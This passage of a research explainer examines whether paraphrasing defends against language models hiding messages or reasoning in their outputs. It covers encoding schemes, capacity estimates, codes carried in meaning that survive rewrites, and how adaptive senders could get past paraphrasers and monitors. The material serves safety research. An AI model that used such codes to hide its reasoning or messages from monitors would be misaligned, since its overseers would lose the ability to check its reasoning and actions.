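# Will Paraphrasing Defenses Against Hidden Messages in Model Outputs Survive Adaptive Attackers?

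## What is a hidden message in a model's output, and what should paraphrasing do to it?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that an observer does not notice it. Cryptography, by contrast, scrambles a message without hiding that it exists. Herodotus describes an early case of steganography, in which a warning reached the Greeks under the wax of a writing tablet. The practice now worries people who oversee large language models, the systems that write text in chatbots and coding agents. A model could word most sentences in several ways, and its choices can encode a hidden message, called the payload, that an ordinary reader does not see. The usual proposed defense is a paraphraser, a second model that rewrites the text in other words, keeping its meaning, before anyone acts on it.

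### The prisoners and the warden

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons set out the standard picture of the problem in 1983. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but every letter passes through the warden, Willie, who will put them in solitary confinement if he detects an encrypted message. So Alice, the sender, has to hide her message in an innocent-looking letter, and Bob, the receiver, has to extract it. Bob's one advantage over Willie is a secret key he shares with Alice, such as a rule for which words in the letter count. Simmons had a practical case in mind, as Anderson and Petitcolas recount in *On The Limits of Steganography* (1998). The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to work out how the other's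 equipment might secretly send more than that.

A passive warden reads the letters and raises the alarm if something looks wrong. An active warden may also change them. Postal censors in the twentieth century were active wardens. They deleted lovers' X's from letters, shifted the hands of watches in shipments and rephrased telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient asked "is father dead or deceased?", which suggests that the exact word carried a hidden message.

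That censor paraphrased the telegram, which kept its meaning but removed whatever the word "dead" had signalled. The censor did not need to know the code, or even be sure there was one, and this is most of the appeal of paraphrasing as a defense. Unlike detection, rewriting everything does not require the warden to tell suspicious texts from innocent ones.

### Chain of thought and encoded reasoning

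Most leading language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Nearly all of these models are Transformers, which do a fixed number of processing steps for each piece of a word they produce. To carry a longer computation forward, a model has to write something down and read it back, so any long enough chain of serial steps must pass through the written text at some point (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). This makes the text worth monitoring. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a now common arrangement in which one language model reviews another's actions, chain of thought, or both, and can block an action before it does harm.

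Encoded reasoning would defeat a monitor of this kind. The model writes reasoning steps into its visible text in a form readers can't follow, then uses them later. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) deliberately trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to do this in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. The model answered political questions after reading a short biography of the user, which gave the user's birth year and the age at which they had liked or disliked a newly elected president. To infer the user's political leaning, the model first had to work out the election year. It was trained to begin its answer with one of 18 bland sentences, one for each possible year. For example, "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" stood for 1972. The model then used its opening sentence to choose the answer the user would like, and it matched the user's views 80% of the time,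 against 54% with no intermediate step. A version with randomly chosen openings did no better than answering directly, so the gain came from the code and not from the extra words.

Would a model learn this without someone teaching it a code? The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, found that models readily learn to pass on a hidden value that someone hands them, but mostly fail to learn a disguised computation, in which each hidden value depends on the one before. Typically the first few values came out right and the rest were at chance. Schulz and colleagues infer that the models had worked out those few internally and merely written them down, without reading them back. The exception was a visible task full of arbitrary choices, where disguised reasoning did appear. No one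 has yet observed it in a production model. (Schulz and colleagues call the disguised kind "steganographic reasoning" and keep "encoded reasoning" for text that is openly illegible, which is not how Roger and Greenblatt use the term.)

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, describes models' control over their own reasoning text as low. This is reassuring, but it may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, from November 2026, reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that control.

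Some concealed reasoning is never written down, so a paraphraser has no text to rewrite. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AI Security Institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model tested could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes.

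### Who receives the message, and where the paraphraser sits

In encoded reasoning, Alice and Bob are the same model at different moments. They don't need to exchange a key, because whatever private association the model uses to write the code is still there when it reads. Bob reads the text almost as soon as Alice writes it, so a paraphraser has to act before the model continues. If a developer paraphrases only a copy of the reasoning for the monitor and lets the model continue from the original, the hidden steps will still work, and the monitor will lose any odd wording that might have revealed them.

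A model can also write to another model. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes this case with a sender, a receiver and an auditor in the warden's role. If the receiver is a copy of the sender, the two may again share a code without agreeing on one. A different model, or a person outside the organisation, would have to get the code from somewhere, such as a common source of training data or someone who planted it. But an outsider on the public internet has time to collect a thousand answers and decode them.

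These cases need a paraphraser in different places. Against encoded reasoning, it belongs between reasoning steps. Roger and Greenblatt propose rewriting a long chain of thought at several points, so that little hidden information gets from one part to the next. Commenters on *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, an Alignment Forum post about Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, suggest a more detailed version in which the model pauses after each chunk, another model rewrites the chunk, and the first model continues from the rewrite. An exploratory attempt lowered performance, but the result is hard to interpret because cutting the reasoning into chunks caused some of the drop by itself, and a model may simply do worse when continuing from text unlike its own.

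The paraphraser can rewrite text passing between two models, or, if the receiver is outside the organisation, rewrite text before it is published. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) tests the second placement and finds that some hidden messages carried by the content of the reasoning survive an ordinary paraphrase.

The remaining place is the training pipeline. Developers often train one model on text written by another, and a code in that text could pass to the new model. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* describes an experiment of this kind, in which the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 correct math solutions from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The experimenters then trained the base model (the version from before it learned to reason at length) on the paraphrases. It scored almost as well on a standard math test as it did when trained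 on the originals. If the original solutions had relied heavily on a code in their wording, the paraphrases should have taught the model less.

One commenter objected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might also have known the code and preserved it. A similar concern applies wherever the paraphraser is placed, because a paraphraser that secretly colludes with the model writing the text, or repeats its signals without noticing them, is no use. The standard answer is to use a trusted paraphraser, usually a weaker model, that the developer assumes cannot read the hidden message or pass it on.

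### Counting the bits

How much a text can hide, and how much a paraphraser removes, are questions for information theory. The starting point is entropy, the average uncertainty of a choice, in bits. If option i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Suppose a model can open its answer with any of four equally good sentences. If all four are equally likely, the entropy of the choice is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and Alice can use it to send Bob any two-bit message: 00, 01, 10 or 11. If ordinary answers use the four openings with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits. If Alice wants her openings to look normal, she has to keep to those proportions, so she can send at most 1.75 bits per answer on average.

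Mutual information measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. Write M for Alice's message and M̂ for what Bob decodes after the paraphraser has been at work. Then

I(M; M̂) = H(M) − H(M | M̂),

which is Bob's uncertainty about the message before he decodes, minus the uncertainty he still has afterwards. Go back to the four equally likely openings. With no paraphraser, Bob recovers everything and the mutual information is 2 bits. If the paraphraser always puts in the same opening, it is zero. Now take a mediocre paraphraser that leaves the opening alone half the time and otherwise draws one of the four at random. Bob reads the right message five times in eight, and the mutual information falls to about 0.45 bits.

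Capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of encoding can achieve, and it equals the rate at which Alice can send reliably if she uses many texts. The mediocre paraphraser garbles three messages in eight, which slows Alice down but doesn't stop her, because she can spread one message over many answers with enough redundancy for Bob to correct the errors. Over a hundred answers, she can send close to 45 bits, or roughly six characters of text.

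Capacity is hard to measure by experiment because it is a maximum over every possible scheme. Roger and Greenblatt report that under the right conditions paraphrasing leaves no more than about 3 bits per kilobyte, but that figure covers only the schemes they tried, and a better scheme could raise it. A monitor's failure to find a message is even weaker evidence of low capacity because, as Anwar and colleagues point out, an encrypted text can keep all its information in this sense and still be useless to a reader without the key.

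### What a good rewrite does

The scratchpad post describes a one-bit code in which a model uses a bulleted list to mean one thing and a numbered list to mean another. A paraphraser that swapped the two list types would change every such document but remove no information, because anyone who knew about the swap could undo it. To destroy the bit, the paraphraser must standardize the lists (always use bullets) or randomize them (toss a coin each time). A large change in the text is therefore poor evidence that the hidden message is gone.

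Compression is a stronger variant of the same defense, in which the second model shortens the text to what the reader needs. Anderson and Petitcolas explain why this should work using equivalence classes, which are groups of texts that share a meaning or effect. The sender hides a message by choosing one member of a group. A compressor needs only one representative for the whole group, and substituting it erases the sender's choice. The wording can therefore hide at most the difference between the text's size under lossless compression and its size under lossy compression. If a text takes 800 bits to store exactly and 500 bits to store in meaning alone, its wording can hide at most 300 bits.

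The other 500 bits are harder to remove. Alice may be able to signal through what she says, for instance by choosing which of several good examples to give, and a rewrite that preserves the meaning will keep her example. A compressor that drops all examples would prevent this, but the reader would lose whatever was useful in them.

### An adversary who knows the defense

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the opponent knows the method, as long as the key is secret. Cryptographers still follow this principle, and it extends to other defenses, which should hold when their design is known. In the jail example, Willie should assume that Alice knows how he rewrites the letters. An adaptive attacker is one who knows the defense and optimizes against it. With language models, this optimization can happen without anyone intending it. If developers train a model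 with a paraphraser in the loop and reward correct answers, training will favor any code that survives the paraphraser.

Roger and Greenblatt did not test against such an adversary. They assume the paraphraser "plays second", meaning that developers will train it after fixing the weights of the model that might be hiding messages, so they left out schemes that exploit a particular paraphraser's blind spots. This assumption is reasonable for some deployments, but not for one where the sender keeps learning.

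According to Anderson and Petitcolas, an active warden may be able to block the hidden channel completely if the warden's model of the communication is as good as the prisoners' own and the meaning separates cleanly from the redundancy around it. A trusted paraphraser may not meet the first condition, since developers choose it for being weaker than the model whose output it rewrites.

Researchers have tried a similar defense for image classifiers. They compressed or randomly resized each picture before classifying it, hoping to destroy whatever an attacker had added. Most of these defenses failed once attackers took the transformation into account. Will paraphrasing and compression work any better against a sender who knows the output will be rewritten?

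## How much hidden information did paraphrasing remove when it was first measured?

In the same October 2023 paper as the election-year experiment, Roger and Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, measured how well paraphrasing worked against senders that weren't adapting to it. They had no model to test that was already hiding its reasoning. Earlier tests had found that rewording a model's reasoning on math and logic problems barely affected its answers, so the wording probably held no hidden information for a paraphraser to remove.

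The researchers wrote programs that used language models as components to hide messages in text, and made these programs as strong as they could. If no language model can hide messages better than these programs, then the amount of information the programs get past the paraphraser is an upper bound on what a model could get past it.

### Four steps

In each trial, a program answered a question and hid a random string of bits in the answer. A paraphraser then rewrote the answer, and a decoder built to match that program tried to recover the string from the rewritten version. Finally, a judge scored the quality of both the original and the rewritten answer.

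The quality score penalizes a paraphraser that destroys every hidden message by returning a blank page, and an encoder that hides more information by writing gibberish. Roger and Greenblatt wanted neither encoding nor paraphrasing to reduce quality much. They reasoned that training would weed out a model whose hidden messages made its answers noticeably worse.

Roger and Greenblatt drew 256 questions at random from AlpacaEval, a varied set of instructions, many of them open-ended, and used 254 multiple-choice math problems from AQUA-RAT. The score was the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference answer from an older or weaker model. On the math problems, they ignored whether the final answer was right, since any paraphraser can copy a letter from A to E. The math scores therefore measure how good the reasoning looked, not whether it was accurate.

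The experiments covered six encoding schemes of three kinds. Two slightly shifted the model's choice of words, a method adapted from watermarks, the statistical marks that let a developer recognize its own model's text. Two put the message in a stock phrase at the start of the answer. In the other two, a model was asked to hide a 30-bit string (six characters) somewhere in its answer, and the same model was then asked to find it.

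Both paraphrasers were GPT-3.5-Turbo with written instructions. The plain one had to change the wording and format but keep all the information. The context-aware one also received the original question and had to keep only what was relevant to answering it. This matters when the message is in an irrelevant remark, which a plain paraphraser will reword but keep.

### Estimating capacity from perfect recoveries

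A 30-bit string has about a billion possible values. To measure the mutual information properly, Roger and Greenblatt would have had to find out how often each value turns into each of the others, and they had about 250 answers per dataset. They measured one number instead: f, the fraction of answers from which the decoder recovered the whole message. They then assumed that in all other cases every wrong message was equally likely to come out. If the message is n bits long, this gives a capacity of

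C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)).

The n is the number of bits Bob would learn over a perfect channel. The two terms after it add up to the uncertainty the paraphraser introduces about whether the message survived and, if it didn't, which of the 2ⁿ − 1 wrong messages replaced it.

Suppose Alice hides 6 bits and Bob recovers them perfectly a quarter of the time, so n = 6 and f = 0.25. The middle term is 0.25 × log₂ 4 = 0.5. The last term is 0.75 × log₂(63/0.75) ≈ 4.8. So C is about 6 − 0.5 − 4.8 = 0.7 bits.

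Bob gets less than a quarter of the 6 bits, or 1.5 bits, because he can't tell the good messages from the garbled ones. This penalty matters less with longer messages, and C approaches fn. A 30-bit message that survives one time in twenty has a capacity of about 1.2 bits per answer. This per-answer average conceals the fact that nineteen of the twenty answers carry nothing and one carries all six characters.

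Roger and Greenblatt expect the formula to underestimate capacity, because it counts a message with one wrong bit as conveying nothing. Suppose every failure in the 6-bit example were a single flipped bit in a random position. Bob would then learn 3.25 bits per answer, but the formula would still give 0.7.

Roger and Greenblatt checked their results against two other estimates. One treated each bit as a separate channel and drastically underestimated the information in some schemes. The other gave partial credit according to how many bits had flipped. It produced the highest figures, mostly because of overfitting (it found 0.1 bits of information in 256 random messages that contained none). They concluded that the choice of estimate made little difference to their results for these six schemes. It could still matter for a scheme designed to lose a few bits at a time.

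### What got through

Before paraphrasing, some of the schemes hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost all of them hid less than 2 bits per answer. Roger and Greenblatt say in their post about the study that a math answer is about 750 bytes long, so 2 bits per answer is roughly the 3 bits per kilobyte in their headline. The conversion is loose, because GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to the open-ended instructions averaged 1,310 bytes, which would make 2 bits per answer about 1.5 bits per kilobyte.

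Either way, two bits is less than half a percent of what an answer could hold. Roger and Greenblatt measured the entropy of answers from Llama2-7B-Chat, a small open model, by adding up its uncertainty about each next token. The entropy was 521 bits per answer on the math problems and 783 on the instructions. That is about how much Alice could hide with perfect coding and no paraphraser while keeping her text statistically normal.

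I don't think the paraphraser accounts for all of this, because the four schemes that worked by instructing a model were meant to send at most 30 bits. The experiment shows that paraphrasing removed most of a small message, but not how much would be left of a message that used most of the available entropy.

The paraphraser removed considerably more hidden information when it knew the question, especially when messages were planted in irrelevant remarks. Against this context-aware version, only the two schemes that let the model choose where to hide the message got a non-negligible amount through, and these schemes also hurt quality the most. The model often pasted the hidden string into its answer as an invented name. In one case, the user asked for a password of at least ten characters, and the model supplied the hidden string, which was six random-looking characters. The paraphraser copied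 it unchanged, as it would have to copy any password.

It is hard for a paraphraser to block a hidden string by detecting it. Suppose the paraphraser and the decoder each detect an n-bit string with probability q, independently. The string gets through when the paraphraser misses it and the decoder doesn't, so the channel carries about nq(1 − q) bits per answer on average. If each detects nine strings out of ten (q = 0.9), a 30-bit string still carries 2.7 bits per answer.

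Roger and Greenblatt therefore added another check, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo rated how suspicious each answer looked, and answers rated above a threshold lost points. This ruled out the blatant cases. A version of one scheme adapted to the check still transmitted about 2 bits per answer, with no suspicion penalty and only a small loss of quality. This is the only case in the study of a sender adapting to a defense, and it adapts to the suspicion check rather than the paraphraser. Roger and Greenblatt say that paraphrasing holds hidden information to 3 bits per kilobyte "under the right conditions", by which they mean a context-aware paraphraser combined with a penalty for odd-looking answers.

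Paraphrasing lowered the scores of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to the open-ended instructions by 8%, even when the answers hid nothing. The loss was much smaller on the math problems, though still measurable. Most of a math explanation's value lies in a few insights, which a paraphraser can preserve. Roger and Greenblatt expect larger losses on tasks where the exact wording matters, such as writing poetry or making a text clearer.

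### Why the paraphraser should be the weaker model

To test the idea of a trusted paraphraser, Roger and Greenblatt mostly had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite GPT-4's outputs. The hope is that rewriting a good answer is easier than producing one, so a weaker model can keep the stronger model's insights and remove any hidden message.

They tested the first half of this hope on the math problems by comparing context-aware paraphrasing with cruder ways of removing GPT-4's wording. They deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answer, or used the same stock reasoning every time. They also had GPT-3.5-Turbo write its own reasoning, and either attached GPT-4's final answer afterward or gave it that answer as a hint. Paraphrasing beat all of these methods and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the paraphraser was doing more than answering the question again by itself.

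The second half, that the weaker model can't read or relay the code, is closer to an assumption. Some experiments didn't have a weaker paraphraser. The watermarking schemes needed access to the model's word probabilities, so Roger and Greenblatt ran them on Llama2-7B-Chat, which is less capable than the GPT-3.5-Turbo that rewrote its text. In the tests with the suspicion check, GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote the text and paraphrased it. It could find some of the hidden strings when told to look for them, so trusting it as a paraphraser depended on nobody having told it to look, which is a weaker basis for trust than being unable to read the code.

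At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, paraphrase GPT-4's answers added 5% to their cost. It also added about 50% to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

### The order of moves

Roger and Greenblatt assumed that the paraphraser could adapt to the attacker's strategy, so they left out jailbreaks, which are texts that manipulate the paraphraser into ignoring its instructions, and searches for answer formats that the paraphraser happens to leave unchanged. They argue that a paraphraser trained against these attacks would learn to defeat them.

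However, they didn't train one. The paraphraser in the experiments was an off-the-shelf model with a few lines of instructions, and they left the training to future work. The tests therefore had a fixed set of encoders facing a fixed paraphraser, and the benefit of moving second was something the defender was expected to have later. (The order of moves turned out to matter a great deal for image classifiers.)

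If the model trains with the paraphraser in place, it may learn a code that survives paraphrasing. To avoid this, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training without the paraphraser and adding it only at deployment. If performance doesn't drop, the model probably wasn't relying on anything that the paraphraser destroys. If training without one does produce encoded reasoning, a developer could train with one paraphraser and deploy a very different one, hoping that the code was specific to the first. The 2023 experiments don't show whether it would be.

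### What a weak paraphraser cannot rewrite

Some text is hard to paraphrase safely even without an adaptive sender. Roger and Greenblatt divide the problem into limits on what the paraphraser can write and what it can understand.

If a strong model signals through its choice of example, the paraphraser may understand the explanation but be unable to find another example that works. A more extreme case is a large prime number in cryptographic code. The paraphraser might flag the prime as a possible signal but be unable to generate a new one.

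A paraphraser's limited understanding is also a problem with computer code. If a program calls two functions in a row, the order may be arbitrary, in which case it can encode one bit of a hidden message, or the second call may depend on the first. Telling which is true can require a deep understanding of the whole codebase. A paraphraser without that understanding must either keep the order, which might preserve the message, or swap the calls, which might break the program.

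The proposed remedy is to make the stronger model write text that is easier to paraphrase. An evaluator could penalize an unusual example where a standard one exists, or a prime that doesn't come from a common cryptographic library, and coding standards could limit the number of optional choices. This seems sensible to me, but the evaluator has to recognize unnecessary choices, and a weak evaluator may struggle with that for the same reasons a weak paraphraser does. The experiments on the two datasets didn't test this remedy. Roger and Greenblatt warn that code and scientific papers might be harder to paraphrase than anything they tried.

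They assume that the text to be paraphrased is clearly delimited, setting aside cases where it isn't, and expect that paraphrasing a few words at a time within a short chain of thought would be difficult. They also exclude one-off coordination between models at a critical moment, which might need only a single bit.

### Were the test messages too strong or too weak?

The 3-bit figure is an upper bound only if the hand-built schemes were at least as good as any a model would devise. Roger and Greenblatt give reasons to think the hand-built schemes were better. The programs that ran them could take many steps in sequence, whereas a model has to choose each word in a single pass. The encoder and decoder also shared a scheme fixed in advance. Finally, people can spend hundreds of hours designing a code and keep that research out of the model's training data.

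For encoded reasoning, evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested 34 models, from older ones to the frontier, by prompting them to reason secretly inside text about something else. In every model family and task type compared, hidden reasoning produced worse results than writing meaningless filler before answering. This fits what Schulz and colleagues found by other means, that disguising a computation is much harder to learn than disguising a message. A scheme that gives the encoder a finished bit string avoids the harder task, because the encoder only has to disguise a message.

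But that only helps with encoded reasoning. If the threat is a message from one model to another, the sender may well have a finished string to hide, which would make the test fair.

On the other hand, there is reason to worry that a model that has gone through long reinforcement learning might find codes that depend on irregularities of language people can't easily describe. Training has produced a hidden code in images without anyone designing it. CycleGAN, a 2017 system that learned to convert pictures from one style to another and back, learned to hide subtle information in the converted picture so that it could reconstruct the original more accurately. Some of that information was spread across the picture.

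The other worry is that the gap between the two models could be wider in practice. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were one generation apart. If the newest model that developers can trust as a paraphraser is several generations behind the model they want to use, it may lose too much of the content or miss too many of the choices that could carry hidden information. Roger and Greenblatt say their method can't be used to predict whether this will happen.

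### Has anyone repeated it?

Researchers have reused parts of the evaluation, but no one appears to have repeated all of it, including the quality score and the weaker trusted paraphraser, on models from 2025 or 2026.

The closest measurement is in Shportko (2026), *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, which applies the same capacity formula to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. The scheme hid 3 bits in each sentence of 300 short passages. The decoder read 95.7% of sentences correctly before paraphrasing and 54.8% after, where guessing would give 12.5%. Shportko converts these accuracies to about 39 bits per kilobyte before paraphrasing and 14 after.

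Those last figures are rough because the calculation combines an accuracy per sentence with a message length per kilobyte. Applying the formula per sentence gives about 2.6 bits before paraphrasing and 0.7 after, a somewhat larger reduction. Even so, the amount left is several times the 2023 figure, so a different scheme was enough to exceed it, although the conditions favored the sender. One family of models did the encoding, decoding and paraphrasing, and Shportko didn't score the quality of the text, so some of the extra capacity may have come from lower text quality, which the 2023 test would have counted.

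In their main tests, Zhou and May also had each of four recent open-weight models paraphrase its own output, and found that many short messages survived a standard paraphrase intact. Developers would be relying on a weaker, trusted paraphraser, and neither study shows how well one would work against a current model.

Anthropic has also used paraphrasing to look for a code rather than remove one, starting with the Claude 3.7 Sonnet experiment in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*. In that experiment, training on paraphrased solutions worked almost as well as training on the originals. To check whether the reasoning mattered at all, the experimenters also trained the model on empty reasoning and on counting from 1 to 3,000 before answering, and both did poorly.

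Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of that model's system card (the developer's report on a model's capabilities and risks), accuracy on math problems was about 86% whether the training data contained the original reasoning or paraphrases of it. With no reasoning, accuracy fell to 16%.

This is good evidence that the model's math performance didn't depend on its exact wording, but it doesn't measure how much information the model could hide. A model that could hide many bits might have no use for them on math problems, and the test would then find nothing. As Anwar and colleagues point out, the test also can't detect a code that survives paraphrasing, because such a code would be in both sets of training data.

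Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists no section on encoded content. It describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

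## Can a message survive a rewrite that keeps the meaning?

A hidden message can get past a paraphraser in two ways. It may be encoded in wording that the paraphraser leaves unchanged, in which case a more thorough rewrite would help. Or it may be encoded in the meaning, which even a perfect paraphraser would preserve.

A hidden message can be in a text's wording, layout or sentence structure (a surface channel), or in what the text says, such as which example or method the writer chose (a meaning channel).

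### Meaning and wording as two amounts of entropy

Call the question Q, the answer A and the answer's meaning S. The conditional entropy H(A | Q) is the average uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the question. It has two parts:

H(A | Q) = H(S | Q) + H(A | S, Q).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the answer's meaning. The second is the uncertainty about its wording once the meaning is known. The equation follows from the chain rule for entropy, by which the uncertainty about S and A together is the uncertainty about S plus whatever uncertainty about A remains once S is known. Because the answer determines its meaning, the uncertainty about both together is just the uncertainty about A.

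Now imagine a perfect paraphraser. It works out S from the original text, discards the original wording, and writes S out again in words chosen at random. Bob sees only the new text, A′, and its only link to Alice's text is S. Whatever he learns about her message M has to come through S, so

I(M; A′ | Q) ≤ H(S | Q).

The paraphraser has removed the whole of the second term and none of the first.

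Suppose a model solves a problem in three parts and can choose among four equally good methods for each part. Each choice has an entropy of log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so H(S | Q) is 6 bits. If the model could also word the finished solution in 4,096 equally likely ways, that adds 12 bits, for a total of 18. A perfect paraphraser removes the 12 bits that come from wording. Alice still has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of methods, and she can assign a different six-bit message to each. Bob notes which methods the paraphrase uses and looks up the message. He recovers all 6 bits every time, even after further paraphrasing.

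The three choices have 6 bits of entropy only if ordinary solutions use the four methods equally often. If they use one standard method 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the entropy falls from 2 bits to about 0.85 per choice, or about 2.5 bits in total. Alice could still send 6 bits by choosing freely, but her solutions would start to look unusual. The penalty for unusual examples that Roger and Greenblatt propose would therefore reduce the amount of hidden information that paraphrasing can't remove. They call the troublesome cases "high entropy major choices".

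No one seems to know how large the meaning term is in real answers. Roger and Greenblatt measured 521 bits for a math answer, but that total includes both meaning and wording. If only 2% of it came from choices about what to say, about 10 bits would survive a perfect paraphrase, five times the roughly 2 bits that got through in their tests. The two figures are compatible because Roger and Greenblatt built none of their schemes specifically to signal through a choice between equally good methods.

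What counts as meaning also depends on what the paraphraser has to keep. The methods are part of S if it must keep them, but if it only has to keep the final result, they count as wording and it can replace them all with standard ones. The total is still 18 bits, but 6 of them move from the first term to the second, where the paraphraser can remove them. The context-aware paraphraser in the 2023 tests also treated less of the text as meaning when it dropped remarks that were irrelevant to the question. Keeping even less turns paraphrasing into compression, which can put an upper bound on the hidden information.

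### Six planted codes

Anwar and colleagues tested how real paraphrasers treat the two kinds of channel. In their task, a model reads a loan application and writes a summary. In a separate run, the model sees only the summary and decides whether to accept the application. The researchers rigged the data so that the right decision depended entirely on which of two nationalities the applicant had. The applicant's finances alone pointed to the right decision only about 70% of the time, so if the model did much better, it had to be getting the nationality from a one-bit code hidden in the summary.

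The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, to write and read six codes: two structural, two syntactic and two semantic. Structural codes use the text's formatting and syntactic codes use its words and sentence forms, so both are surface channels. Semantic codes are meaning channels because they use what the summary says.

The same model, without the fine-tuning, then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries for each code, using one of two prompts. The milder prompt, which the experimenters adapted from Anthropic's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked for a standard style but told the model to keep every detail and not to shorten the text. The more aggressive prompt told it to disrupt every feature that might hide a message, including formatting, word choice and sentence structure, while preserving the meaning. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model then made the right decision.

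| Type of code | Original summary | Milder paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural, first code | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Structural, second code | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Syntactic, first code | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Syntactic, second code | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Semantic, first code | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Semantic, second code | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neither prompt had much effect on the semantic codes. For the second code, about 83% of the two-word sequences in the aggressive paraphrases were new, and the model still decided correctly every time. This is expected, because the signal was in the meaning, which the paraphraser was instructed to keep, and not in the wording.

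The milder prompt's results on the surface channels are more surprising, because only one of the four codes fell to the level of guessing even though each used a single feature with no redundancy. The milder prompt mostly rearranged existing phrases. Between 27% and 54% of its two-word sequences were new, compared with 68% to 84% for the aggressive prompt. A real paraphraser can therefore leave much of the wording term in place, as well as all of the meaning term.

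The aggressive prompt did much better on the surface channels, but the table probably overstates how much it removed. The fine-tuned model had learned to read codes in original summaries, and the experimenters didn't retrain it on paraphrased ones. For the first syntactic code, the model scored 38%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. If the two decisions were equally common, a receiver who noticed this could reverse every answer and be right 62% of the time. A sender and receiver who had practiced on paraphrased summaries might do even better.

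### What the aggressive rewrite cost

To check whether the paraphrases kept the content, Anwar and colleagues had the model compare 600 pairs of originals and paraphrases for each prompt, looking at financial facts, employment details, and anything added or dropped. It judged that the milder prompt had preserved the content in 97% of cases and the aggressive prompt in 84%. (The judge was the same model that wrote the paraphrases, so it may have missed some of its own errors.)

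Some of the errors were serious. The aggressive paraphrases replaced exact figures with vague descriptions or left them out. One gave annual expenses of $18,742 as monthly expenses, making them twelve times as high. Another changed 12 years to "a decade and a half".

To find out whether such errors mattered, the experimenters trained another copy of the model on ordinary summaries with no code in them, then had it decide on 2,000 such summaries before and after paraphrasing. With the aggressive prompt, its overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%, but it became more likely to accept applications. Accuracy on applications it should have accepted rose from 71% to 74%, while accuracy on those it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%. Anwar and colleagues explain that rejections tend to depend on specific bad news, such as high expenses, which vague language removes. The twelvefold error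 in expenses would push toward rejection, so the shift is the net effect of many mistakes.

For the semantic codes, the hidden bit survived the aggressive prompt more reliably than the ordinary content did. The model read the bit correctly 95% and 100% of the time, while the judge found the content intact in only 81% and 86% of the summaries it checked. This is likely because a signal spread over a whole summary is harder to lose than a figure that appears once. So a developer can't assume that a rewrite rough enough to damage the content has also destroyed the message.

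Anwar and colleagues conclude only that paraphrasing can fail, and they give several reasons not to generalize further. They planted the codes by training on explicit examples, and a code that developed by itself during reinforcement learning might be noisier and easier to disrupt. The task was synthetic, and loan summaries leave a writer unusual freedom in what to say. Each code also used a single channel, whereas a real one might combine several.

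There is some evidence that meaning channels can develop without being planted. Anwar and colleagues recount an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who devised the original loan task. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a model first learned a code in the tone of its summaries, which other models could read, and learned a private code only after much more training. Anwar and colleagues saw only the first stage in their own version of the experiment. An untrained model that read the summaries predicted the decisions as well as the trained one, at about 88%, so a message in the meaning that survives paraphrasing can still be plain to a monitor.

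### What does unchanged performance show?

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters knew there was a code because they had put it there. Developers more often have a model's reasoning without knowing whether it contains a code, and they paraphrase it to see whether anything gets worse.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues tried this on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, usually after three to six sentences of reasoning. Another language model, which hadn't seen the question, paraphrased the first sentence of the reasoning, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the original model continued from the paraphrase and gave an answer. The experimenters didn't paraphrase the complete reasoning, because the last sentences nearly always state the answer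 and any decent paraphrase would have repeated it.

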